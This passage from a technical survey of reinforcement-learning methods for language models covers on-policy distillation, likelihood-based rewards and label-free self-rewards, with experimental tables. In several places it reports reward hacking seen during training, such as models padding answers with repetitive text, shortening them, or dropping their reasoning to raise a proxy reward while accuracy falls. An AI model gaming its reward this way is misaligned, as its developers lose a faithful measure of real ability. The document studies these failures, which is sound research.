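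The paper proves that policy gradient methods converge to the closest of the perfectly correct policies, but the proof assumes that the set of policies is convex, which is generally not true for neural networks. The theorem also uses KL in the opposite direction from the one that best predicts forgetting. This made little difference in the toy experiment, where the two directions explained 93% and 96% of the variation in forgetting.

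Reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely, but this does not seem to be what preserves the old skills. On the chemistry task, training only on the model's own correct samples preserved them about as well as GRPO did. An offline method that also trained against another model's wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also traced the difference to on-policy text. For fine-tuning, they used answers from a 70-billion-parameter model and kept only those that passed a check for correctness. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the gains on the new task and the average drops on other tasks, in percentage points, were:

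| New task | Supervised fine-tuning: gain / drop | REINFORCE: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

Models trained with REINFORCE, used here without an advantage estimate, learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions.

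The reverse, mode-seeking direction of KL can preserve more old knowledge than the forward, mode-covering direction. Chen, Razin and colleagues illustrated why with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. If the model is a single curve that has to move, the forward direction keeps slightly more of the old knowledge. If the model already has two curves, the reverse direction moves only the one nearer the new task and leaves the other almost intact, while the forward direction stretches the nearer curve and then takes probability from the old one to cover the new task. The reverse direction protects old knowledge less when the new task is very far from anything the model already does.

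Their experiments gave less support to KL as a predictor. Across models, methods and tasks, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52. One reason may be that the divergence varies so much between tasks. When they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the larger model's answers, the divergence was 48 for general knowledge and 1,255 for arithmetic puzzles, although the drops were similar, at 28.9 and 24.2 points.

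When the same Llama model was fine-tuned on the original model's own correct samples, it lost 34.6 points on general knowledge, more than it lost when learning from the larger model's text. This result is harder to explain, because by the argument in *RL's Razor* these samples represent the closest perfectly correct policy, so the model should forget little. Drawing new correct samples at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting. The text apparently has to come from something close to the current model, and the original model's samples soon become outdated.

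Thinking Machines saw the same problem after fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered samples. The model's instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. They suggest that each batch differs slightly from the model's probabilities by chance, so the first update moves the model a little. From then on, it is learning from text written by a slightly different model, and the error grows.

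### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation also trains on the current model's text, but scores every token. It needs no reference answer and no verifier, only a teacher model whose probabilities are worth copying. In one step:

1. The student model writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes, in a single pass, the probability it would have given each token.
3. Each token receives an advantage equal to log π_teacher − log π_student.
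4. The trainer makes a policy gradient update with these advantages.

Suppose the student has written "7 × 6 is" and gives 48 a probability of 0.75 and 42 a probability of 0.25, while the teacher gives them 0.02 and 0.97. If the student writes 48, the advantage is ln(0.02/0.75) = −3.62. If it writes 42, the advantage is +1.36. The average over the student's choices is −2.38, which is minus the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. Training therefore minimises this divergence, called the reverse KL, one token at a time. Each token's advantage depends only on its own score, not on the scores of later tokens.

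Thinking Machines began with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and fine-tuned it on 400,000 prompts with worked solutions, which brought it to 60% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 steps. They estimated that further fine-tuning would have needed about 2 million prompts for the same score:

| Route from 60% to about 70% | Student operations | Teacher operations |
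|---|---|---|
| More fine-tuning (extrapolated) | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ |

On-policy distillation takes about one-ninth as much compute as training on the teacher's solutions if those solutions already exist, and about one-thirtieth as much if the teacher still has to generate them. These estimates assume a 32-billion-parameter teacher, although the one actually used had 8 billion parameters. In a comparison by the Qwen developers, reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours to reach 67.6% on the same competition, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher.

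In another experiment, Thinking Machines isolated the effect of scoring each token. It improved a base model with reinforcement learning, then distilled the result into the original base model. In both stages, the model trained on its own samples and aimed at the same final skill. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps, while distillation needed fewer than 10 and used 50 to 100 times less computation. The comparison somewhat favors distillation, because reinforcement learning had to discover a good strategy before distillation could copy it.

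Distillation can also restore skills that fine-tuning has damaged. After training a Qwen3-8B model on internal company documents mixed with general chat, the same team used the original model as the teacher on ordinary chat prompts:

| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
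| The same mixture, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

If a developer has only a limited number of problems with known answers, it may be better to use them to train the teacher than to train the student directly. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to an 8-billion-parameter teacher and then distilled it into a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The student scored 79.3% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when it learned from rewards directly. Distilling the same teacher before its reinforcement learning worked less well than either.

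### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

A model that scores higher on tests isn't necessarily a better teacher. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried two teachers for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. The first was a copy of the student after additional reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. The second was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family that scored slightly higher than the first teacher, but the student didn't improve when trained with it.

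The improved copy then became the student, with the 7-billion-parameter model as its teacher. The student fell back to roughly its level before reinforcement learning, even though the teacher scored higher than the student. Using the student's own earlier version as the teacher had almost the same effect. The larger model and that earlier version had learned from the same data, so they apparently had the same habits, and copying either one undid what the student had learned since.

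The failing teacher ranked answers about as well as the successful one. Given one correct and one incorrect sample, it gave the correct one the higher average score about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. A teacher can therefore rank whole answers well even if its token scores don't produce a useful update.

Li and colleagues conclude that the teacher must offer something the student hasn't already learned, and that its reasoning must be similar enough to the student's for the student to learn from it. In the successful runs, the overlap between the two models' 16 most likely tokens rose from about 72% to over 91%. When the models' styles were too different at the start, fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of the teacher's answers before distillation helped a good deal.

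The teacher's scores also become less useful further into a sample. Li and colleagues cut off long student answers at different points and let the teacher continue. When they cut after 1,000 tokens, the teacher was 37 percentage points more likely than the student to reach the right answer, but after 16,000 tokens its advantage was only 2 points. This resembles exposure bias, except that here the teacher is continuing unfamiliar text. Of the maximum sample lengths they tried for training, 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best. At 15,000, training became unstable, first at the end of the samples and then at earlier and earlier tokens.

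*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested the effect on learning directly. Training on only the first 30% of each answer worked at least as well as training on all of it, while training on the last 30% taught the student almost nothing. The paper proposes giving each token the weight

w(t) = 1 − (sum of |A| before token t) / (sum of |A| over the sample)

where A is a token's advantage. If 80% of the disagreement between the models occurs before a certain token, that token gets a weight of 0.2. For a 4-billion-parameter student, this raised the AIME 2025 score after ten steps from 42.4% to 49.3%. By the end of training the lead had shrunk to 1.7 points, so the main benefit was speed.

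### A model that teaches itself

If a reference solution exists, the teacher can be the same model with the solution in its prompt. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this on-policy self-distillation in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*. The student is given only the problem and generates an attempt. A frozen copy of the original model gets both the problem and the reference solution, then computes next-token probabilities at each point in the attempt. The loss is the forward KL from this copy to the student over the whole vocabulary. Training uses a full reference text, as in supervised fine-tuning, but never requires the student to reproduce it.

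Some tokens that affect only style, such as the connecting words in a piece of reasoning, produced much larger differences than the mathematics, so the researchers capped each vocabulary entry's contribution to the loss. They reported these average scores on three mathematics competitions:

| Qwen3 model | Start | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO, best | Self-distillation, step 100 | Self-distillation, best |
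|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| 4 billion | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| 8 billion | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

Self-distillation took much less compute than GRPO because it used one sample of 1,024 tokens per problem instead of eight samples of up to 16,000 tokens each. But the "best" columns show the highest scores reached during training, and at step 100 self-distillation beat GRPO's best score only for the smallest model.

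Later work casts doubt on whether the student learns anything from the solution. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a separate thinking stage, and Zhao, Xie and colleagues had used a teacher with thinking switched on and a student with it switched off. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) varied the thinking mode and the solution separately. When tested without thinking, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter students scored 15.2 and 8.6 percentage points higher if their teacher had seen only the problem than if it had also seen the solution. The gains therefore came mostly from copying the teacher's thinking mode.

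Having the solution raised the 4-billion-parameter teacher's accuracy from 1% to 64% on problems it had failed in 12 attempts. With the solution, it also recovered from mistakes in a partial answer in 88.5% of cases, up from 66%. But when Qiu and Agarwal had the teachers classify partial answers as correct so far or not, the teachers detected only 13% to 26% of the faulty ones, even with the solution. The teacher may use the solution to solve the problem again, without identifying where the student went wrong.

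The student also cannot fully copy the teacher, because the teacher's predictions depend on a reference solution that the student is not given. If one solution begins by factoring an equation and another begins with a substitution, the teacher's predictions will differ depending on which one it is given. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that under forward KL the student can at best match the average of the teacher's predictions over the possible solutions, which can make the student less certain about how to proceed. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, traces the same problem to earlier work in robotics. It also cites an experiment in which giving the teacher extra information lowered the accuracy of thinking models by up to 17% in relative terms.

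A related method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), doesn't need a written solution. For coding tasks, its teacher receives error messages from the tests and a successful sample from the same batch. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, noticed that the original coding evaluation reused the training problems. They held out half of the problems for testing and trained three models for 200 steps. GRPO raised scores on the held-out problems by 2.6 to 4.9 percentage points, while SDPO lowered them by 0.5 to 9.9 points. SDPO did raise scores on the training problems, at first faster than GRPO.

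Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the directions in which self-distillation and the policy gradient change the model. They prove that the two directions would be the same if the teacher were the student's own distribution reweighted towards high rewards. In Qwen3 models, however, the self-distillation updates often pointed away from the direction that would have raised the reward on new problems.

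Training on its own samples doesn't protect a model from forgetting other skills if the teacher steers those samples in a poor direction. SDPO trains on the current model's own samples, yet after SDPO training on chemistry, an 8-billion-parameter model lost an average of 16.6 points on biology, materials science, physics and tool use. The same model gained 1.6 points on them when trained with GRPO instead.

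## Using a known answer to score new reasoning

A trainer can use a known answer to train a model's reasoning without a teacher, a verifier or a worked solution. The model writes a reasoning trace and stops before its answer. The trainer then inserts the reference answer after the trace and computes the probability the model assigns to it. The higher this probability, the higher the reward for the trace. As in supervised fine-tuning, the trainer has every token of the answer, but the model generates the reasoning.

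This also works when the reference is a long explanation or a proof, which a simple program can't compare with another. Computing the reward takes a single pass over the reference, and the model doesn't have to write its own answer. However, the reference must come from outside the model. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), rewarding the likelihood of the model's own response led to long, repetitive text.

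### Four ways to compute the reward

Let x be the prompt, z the trace, a the reference answer and |a| its length in tokens. The main rewards are:

- Probability: π(a | x, z)
- Average token probability: (1/|a|) × Σ π(a(t) | x, z, a(<t))
- Log-probability: log π(a | x, z)
- Group log-probability: log( (1/G) × Σ π(a | x, z(i)) ), where the sum runs over G traces for the same prompt

VeriFree, from *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), uses the plain probability. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the average token probability. The group version comes from JEPO, which Tang, Wang and colleagues developed in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) for answers that a program can't check.

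Suppose one trace for 17 × 6 ends in "60 plus 42 is", and the model then gives 102 a probability of 0.9. Two other traces contain mistakes and leave 102 with much less:

| Probability of 102 after the trace | Probability reward | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −9.21 |

The probability reward gives the two bad traces nearly the same score, while the log-probability reward separates them by as much as it separates the better one from the good trace.

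After the first trace, the model's own answer would match the reference nine times in ten. The probability reward is therefore the average reward an exact-match verifier would give, without the randomness of sampling an answer. Tang and colleagues prove that removing this randomness never makes the gradient estimate noisier.

In JEPO, the model's overall probability of producing the reference answer is the average of π(a | x, z) over its traces, and the ideal objective is the logarithm of that average. The ordinary log-probability reward instead maximises the average of the logarithms, which is never larger. For the traces with probabilities 0.9 and 0.01, the logarithm of the average is −0.79 and the average of the logarithms is −2.36. The group reward takes the logarithm after averaging, so it gets closer to the ideal as G grows.

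To find a trace's advantage, JEPO subtracts the same quantity computed without that trace. The good trace gets −0.79 + 4.61 = +3.82 and the bad one gets −0.79 + 0.11 = −0.68. With the ordinary log-probability reward and the other trace as the baseline, the advantages would be +4.50 and −4.50. So when another attempt in the group succeeds, JEPO penalizes a failed attempt much less than the ordinary reward does.

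### The two parts of the gradient

With a verifier, the reward for a given sample doesn't depend on the model's parameters. Here it does, because the same model writes the trace and scores the answer. The expected log-probability reward is the sum of π(z | x) × log π(a | x, z) over all traces. Both factors change during training, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇J = E[ log π(a | x, z) × ∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(a | x, z) ]

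The first term is an ordinary policy gradient on the trace. The second is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, given the model's own trace. Without a trace, only the supervised term remains.

VeriFree multiplies both terms of the gradient, one for the reasoning trace and one for the known answer, by the probability the model assigns to that answer after the trace. If the known answer is 102 and its probability is 0.01, this reduces the supervised gradient on the logit for 102 from 0.99 to about 0.01.

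With the log-probability reward, the supervised term changes the model most after the worst trace, so the model learns to write 102 even when its reasoning leads to a different answer. Tang and colleagues suspect that this is why a heavily weighted supervised term made their models overfit on short answers, where a weight between 0 and 0.01 worked best. For proofs they needed a weight of about 1, probably because a trace only outlines the proof and the model still has to learn to write it out.

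### Results on short answers

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared the rewards directly. They trained Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems with short answers and two sets of prompts with long ones. For the short answers they drew 32 traces per prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning used an exact-match verifier, with a small reward for correct formatting. The Qwen model's results on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, were:

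| Training | Success, most likely tokens | Success, temperature 1 | Perplexity of the reference | Trace length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.19% | 16.63% | 8.92 | 222 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 55.85% | 55.36% | 8.25 | 452 |
| Probability | 56.46% | 53.32% | 5.85 | 429 |
| Average token probability | 57.41% | 47.34% | 1.97 | 420 |
| Log-probability | 56.84% | 44.18% | 1.55 | 381 |
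| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 18.32% | 12.00% | 1.99 | 5 |

When the model always took the most likely token, all the methods with reasoning did about equally well. They differed by about a point, which is small for averages of two runs. Across the four combinations of model and short-answer dataset, log-probability beat ordinary reinforcement learning three times, but only once by a clear margin (32.4% against 28.6%).

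The rewards differ much more in perplexity. Under the probability reward, lowering the correct answer's probability from 0.01 to zero barely reduces the reward, so the model can become completely confident in a wrong answer. The log-probability reward penalizes that heavily, so the model keeps some probability on every plausible answer. At temperature 1, however, the model sometimes samples one of the alternatives, and its success rate falls to 44%, eleven points below ordinary reinforcement learning. Log-probability is therefore a good choice if the system will take the most likely answer or if calibrated probabilities matter, and a worse one if it will draw a single random sample.

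Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested JEPO's more complicated reward with four traces per prompt. They found no consistent gain over the ordinary log-probability reward for the model's most likely answer, but at temperature 1 JEPO did better in all four combinations, by 3.5 to 6.2 points.

### Why the reasoning disappears on long proofs

The same team trained the models on about 50,000 mathematical proofs, with four traces per prompt. No program could grade new proofs, so they measured only the perplexity of held-out human ones. For Qwen:

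| Training | Perplexity of the reference | Trace length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 | 226 |
| Probability | 3.27 | 225 |
| Average token probability | 2.78 | 10 |
| Log-probability | 2.77 | 5 |
| JEPO | 2.78 | 14 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 2.77 | 5 |

The model learned nothing from the probability reward. At a perplexity of 3.27, a 300-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵⁴, so the reward is practically zero whatever the trace contains. The log-probability is about −355, and a trace that lowered the perplexity to 3.2 would raise it to −349, which is a large enough difference to train on.

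The models trained with log-probability methods did learn, but they matched the perplexity of supervised fine-tuning by dropping the reasoning. Their traces shrank to five tokens, which only mark where the reasoning would begin and end. On long answers to general instructions, these rewards also shortened the traces to between 9 and 17 tokens.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute the start of this collapse to the model before reinforcement learning, which gave the reference a higher log-probability after shorter traces because it had mostly learned to answer straight after the question. Reinforcement learning then favoured short traces. Traces also shortened at first on the short-answer problems, but they grew longer again as training continued, presumably because the model needed them to find the answer.

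They tried three ways to stop the collapse. A stronger KL penalty and a penalty for short traces both kept the reasoning long, but made the proofs less predictable. They also had the model practice writing proofs after its own traces before reinforcement learning. The traces then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity only matched that of supervised fine-tuning. The model's unfamiliarity with writing proofs after its traces therefore explains much of the collapse, but not why the reasoning that remained didn't help.

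They offer two possible reasons. Long traces contain more tokens to assign credit to, so the model may need more training before it benefits from them. If so, the penalty for short traces should have helped, but it didn't. Alternatively, a long proof may give the model enough room to reason internally while it writes, whereas a short answer has too few tokens for that. They did not test this.

Tang and colleagues got a better result for JEPO on proofs. Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters trained with JEPO predicted held-out proofs better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning after the same number of passes over the data, and they were still ahead at the end. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, that training ran about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. The models were also bigger, so the longer training may not fully explain the better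 result. Comparing the methods by number of passes also favours JEPO, because each of its passes includes writing several traces and takes far more compute than a pass of fine-tuning.

The case for these rewards is stronger on datasets where a program can check only some of the answers. Tang and colleagues used about 22,000 mathematics problems, and their verifier couldn't check the answers to at least 40% of them. Their combined method used the verifier's reward when at least one sample passed and JEPO when none did. When a language model judged the answers the verifier rejected, both JEPO and the combined method did slightly better than the verifier's reward alone, mostly on the problems the verifier couldn't check.

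### Correct answers in different words

All these rewards depend on the exact wording of the reference. Yu and colleagues chose the average token probability partly to reduce this dependence. Suppose the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Replacing the first token with a synonym of probability 0.05 raises the product fivefold, from 0.0063 to 0.0315, but raises the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55.

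The mean can also be high despite a serious error. In "the answer is 102", suppose the first three tokens are certain and 102 has a probability of 0.01. The mean is still about 0.75, because the model is given the true words before each token. RLPR subtracts the score the reference gets without any reasoning, which removes some of the score that doesn't come from the reasoning. It also skips prompts whose traces all score about the same.

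Yu and colleagues used RLPR to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 77,000 prompts outside mathematics. The model averaged 53.6% on seven tests, compared with 52.6% for a rule-based verifier and 49.4% for their own run of VeriFree. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward signals, reports that RLPR's reward ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time on general questions, compared with 61% for a rule-based verifier and 69% for a verifier model. According to the review, probability rewards still score correct paraphrases too low, and the same method gets different scores in papers that grade answers differently.

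Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, deal with paraphrases by scoring the answer the model actually wrote. Call this answer b. Its reward is

ρ(b) = Σ π(b | x, z(i)) × π(a | x, z(i)) / Σ π(b | x, z(i))

which is the average probability of the reference, with more weight on the traces that make b likely. An answer scores well if the reasoning that leads to it also leads to the reference. With two traces for 17 × 6:

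| Answer b | Probability after trace 1 | Probability after trace 2 | Exact match | Conditional expectation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 (reference) | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.89 |
| one hundred and two | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 112 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.05 |

Xiao and colleagues prove that this reward has the same average as exact match over everything the model might write. The two objectives therefore have the same gradient, so switching to this reward would by itself change only the noise. In practice, the paraphrase gets credit because training uses a shortcut that treats each reward as a fixed number and ignores its dependence on the parameters.

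Some wrong answers get credit too. For one question whose answer was 14, the model received a reward of 0.752 for answering 14, 0.313 for 13 and almost nothing for 94. A count that is off by one is still wrong, though Xiao and colleagues consider the reward for 13 a sensible recognition that it is close. The reward is high because similar reasoning produces 13 and 14.

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics averaged 52.3% on six tests with this reward, 51.7% with a rule-based verifier and 49.5% with exact match. When trained on mathematics, where rules recognise equivalent answers well, it scored 50.8% with this reward and 51.1% with the rules. Because of the extra scoring, training a 4-billion-parameter model with 16 traces per question took 67 hours on four processors, compared with 55 for the rules.

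### Reasoning before ordinary text

Any document contains known continuations, so a trainer can apply the same idea to raw text without anyone writing questions or answers. The model reads the beginning, reasons about what comes next, and gets a reward based on the true next token.

Dong and colleagues used Reinforcement Pre-Training to have a model reason before single tokens. The model's prediction may span several tokens, but it earns the reward only if it exactly matches the start of the true continuation and ends where one of the true tokens ends. Most tokens are too easy to be worth reasoning about, so a 1.5-billion-parameter model first selects positions where it is uncertain.

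Before training, the model had no practice at this task. It predicted only 1.4% of the hardest tokens correctly when it reasoned first, compared with 20.4% when it took the most likely token. The same weakness made the traces shrink in the proof experiment, but here reinforcement learning overcame it. The gain persisted after further reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, when the model scored 58.3%, compared with 52.7% for one that had skipped the new stage.

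This method uses a lot of compute for the amount of text it covers. A run of 1,000 steps, with 256 positions per step and eight samples per position, generates about 2 million samples of up to about 8,000 tokens each to learn from 256,000 tokens of text. Ordinary pre-training would cover the same tokens in a few hundred passes over 1,000-token documents.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replaced the all-or-nothing reward with the information gained by reasoning:

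r = log p(next token | text, trace) − log p̄(next token | text)

Here p̄ is a slowly updated copy of the model, and it predicts without reasoning. If the copy gives the true token a probability of 0.25 and a trace raises it to 0.9, the reward is ln(0.9/0.25) = +1.28. If the trace lowers it to 0.01, the reward is −3.22. Training changes only the probabilities of the trace's tokens and leaves out the supervised term.

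The comparison with the copy does not affect the update. The method draws 16 traces for each position and subtracts their mean reward from the reward of each. The copy's score is the same for all 16, so it cancels, and the update is the same as if the reward were just the log-probability of the next token. Training therefore favours traces that are more useful than the model's other traces, even if none of them is better than no reasoning.

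Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied the method to one random position per document, with traces of up to 2,048 tokens. For the two main models, the average scores on mathematics and science tests were:

| Model | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| The same with RLP | 36.0% | 42.5% |
| Nemotron, 12 billion parameters | 42.8% | 65.3% |
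| The same with RLP | 61.3% | 68.1% |

Later supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a verifier shrank the larger model's lead from 18.5 points to 2.8, so most of its early gain was probably a habit of reasoning that it would have acquired anyway. The smaller model kept more than half of its lead.

RLP on 170 million tokens took as much computation as ordinary training on 6 billion, about 35 times as many. The 1.7-billion-parameter model still scored higher with RLP in that comparison, at 43.4% against 38.0%. RLP also outscored Reinforcement Pre-Training with equal computation, at 42.9% against 35.7%. That second result is weak evidence about larger reasoning models, because a small base model rarely guesses a hard token exactly and so rarely receives an all-or-nothing reward. Both methods have so far served as a short stage after ordinary pre-training, and they need too much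 computation per token to be used on trillions of tokens.

### Starting from part of a solution

A trainer with a full worked solution and a verifier can also give the model the first part of the solution and have it write the rest. The verifier then checks the final answer. This helps most on prompts where every sample would otherwise fail and give GRPO no training signal.

A longer prefix makes success more likely but leaves the model less to work out. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, derive how much to reveal. They want the training text to resemble the correct samples the model would write unaided, if it could find them. When an attempt fails, they use the reference solution instead. The KL divergence from the resulting text to the model's own correct samples is

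KL = log(p / π(r)) − d × S + (1 − d) × log(1 − d)

where p is the model's chance of success without help and π(r) is the probability it gives the reference solution. The prefix affects only d, the chance that the model completes it correctly in a different way, and S, minus the log-probability of the part of the reference still hidden. The last term lies between −0.37 and 0, so the best prefix is roughly the one with the highest d × S.

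Suppose the whole reference has an S of 100. Late in training, an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 44% of the time with the last quarter of the reference hidden and 24% of the time with the last half hidden. The products are about 0.44 × 25 = 11 and 0.24 × 50 = 12, so the prefix with the lower success rate is slightly better. Measuring d for every problem would take too many samples, so the method learns one set of preferences for all problems and updates it as the model improves.

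Wang and colleagues make eight such attempts whenever a group of eight samples fails, and put up to four successes into the group. They tested Qwen3 models on five mathematics competitions, with these pass@12 scores:

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0% | 62.7% |
| BREAD, an earlier prefix method | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| The new method | 67.3% | 70.0% |

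The five competitions have 150 problems, so the smaller model's lead over BREAD is only one problem. The larger model's lead of 11 problems over GRPO is more convincing.

On the smaller model, Wang and colleagues also added the whole reference to failed groups, which lowered the score to 56.7%, well below unassisted GRPO. This fits the earlier evidence that text from another source can disturb a model that already reasons well. With eight more attempts and no prefix, the model reached 60.0%, also below GRPO. There is no obvious reason why extra correct samples from the model itself would do harm, so differences of a few points between these runs may be partly chance.

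## Rewards when no answer is known

When the trainer has no reference answer, verifier or judge for a prompt, the reward can still come from the model's own output. Answers that appear in many samples, or that the model gives with confidence, are right more often than others. Rewards based on agreement between samples or on confidence require only computing time, and they work on any prompt whose final answers a program can compare.

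### How a model scores itself

For a majority-vote reward, the model writes a group of samples. Each sample whose final answer matches the group's most common answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Training then continues as it would with a verifier, usually with GRPO.

In the multiplication example, the model writes 112 half the time and the correct 102 a quarter of the time. Among eight samples, 112 wins the vote about 69% of the time and 102 about 16%, and with more samples 112 wins almost always. If it always wins, the expected reward is simply the probability of 112, and the pushes on the logits are:

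| Answer | Reward for the known answer | Majority-vote reward |
|---|---|---|
| 102 (correct) | +0.1875 | −0.125 |
| 112 | −0.125 | +0.25 |
| 92 | −0.0625 | −0.125 |

Adding the majority-vote pushes to the logits raises the probability of 112 from 0.50 to 0.59 and lowers the probability of 102 from 0.25 to 0.20.

Certainty rewards need no vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, list several, including these:

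| Reward | Formula for a sample y with \|y\| tokens |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/\|y\|) × Σ KL(U ‖ π(· \| x, y(<t))) |
| Low entropy | −(1/\|y\|) × Σ H(π(· \| x, y(<t))) |
| Average log-probability | (1/\|y\|) × Σ log π(y(t) \| x, y(<t)) |
| Probability | Π π(y(t) \| x, y(<t)) |

U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary contains only the three answers above. When their probabilities are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, self-certainty is 0.06 and the low-entropy reward is −1.04. If a reasoning trace raises one answer's probability to 0.9 and lowers the other two to 0.05 each, self-certainty rises to 0.93 and the low-entropy reward to −0.39. Each reward rises by the same amount whether the favored answer is 102 or 112.

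### Sharpening

He et al. argue that all these rewards amplify the preferences the model starts with, an effect called sharpening. With a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that maximises a reward r is the current policy with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. Under majority vote, this multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β). If β is 1 and the penalty is always measured against the latest model, the probability of 112 rises from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 over three complete rounds, while the probability of 102 falls from 0.25 to 0.02. Real training is slower because a single gradient step covers only part of a round.

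If the majority answer never changes and every training step makes it more likely, the model provably ends up always giving that answer. This helps only if the answer is correct.

To see this on individual problems, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding average log-probability. On 22 of them, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong. It changed from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one.

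Training on any one of six problems taught the model to solve two problems it had not trained on, even though the highest-scoring samples for the six were mostly wrong. The theorem can't explain this because it treats each problem separately.

### Accuracy rises, then falls

Majority-vote training on about 17,000 mathematics problems at first matched or beat training on the true answers, as measured on problems from three competitions. Then the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. He et al. varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples for five self-derived rewards, and performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data.

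The rewards failed in different ways. Each token multiplies the probability reward by a factor below 1, so the model learned to write very short answers. The average log-probability and low-entropy rewards are averaged over tokens, so the model padded its answers with repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Majority vote and self-certainty deteriorated most slowly.

In runs of 600 steps, training stayed stable on datasets of 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on datasets of 512 or more. The model also changed less in the smallest runs. Its final KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

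Even training on 32 problems whose majority votes were nearly all wrong did not harm the model, and its accuracy on two competitions rose. He and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to a few problems without changing its general behavior, which would explain the lack of harm but not the gain. Small sets also suit test-time training, in which the model trains on the problems it has to answer. Training on the 40 problems of a competition raised accuracy on them and on a second competition without causing a collapse.

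He and colleagues define the "model collapse step" as the step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards agree with the true ones. Across seven models, it ranged from 14 to 195 steps, and the models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with known answers. Measuring it took 5.6 times fewer tokens than running that training on every model. Finding the collapse step requires the true answers, so only the majority-vote training works without labels, although the paper describes the measure itself as needing none.

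The results depend heavily on the model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen and Llama models for longer on 1,024 problems. Training with self-certainty as the reward collapsed in every setting. Majority vote brought lasting gains only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose developers had pre-trained it on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical data. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

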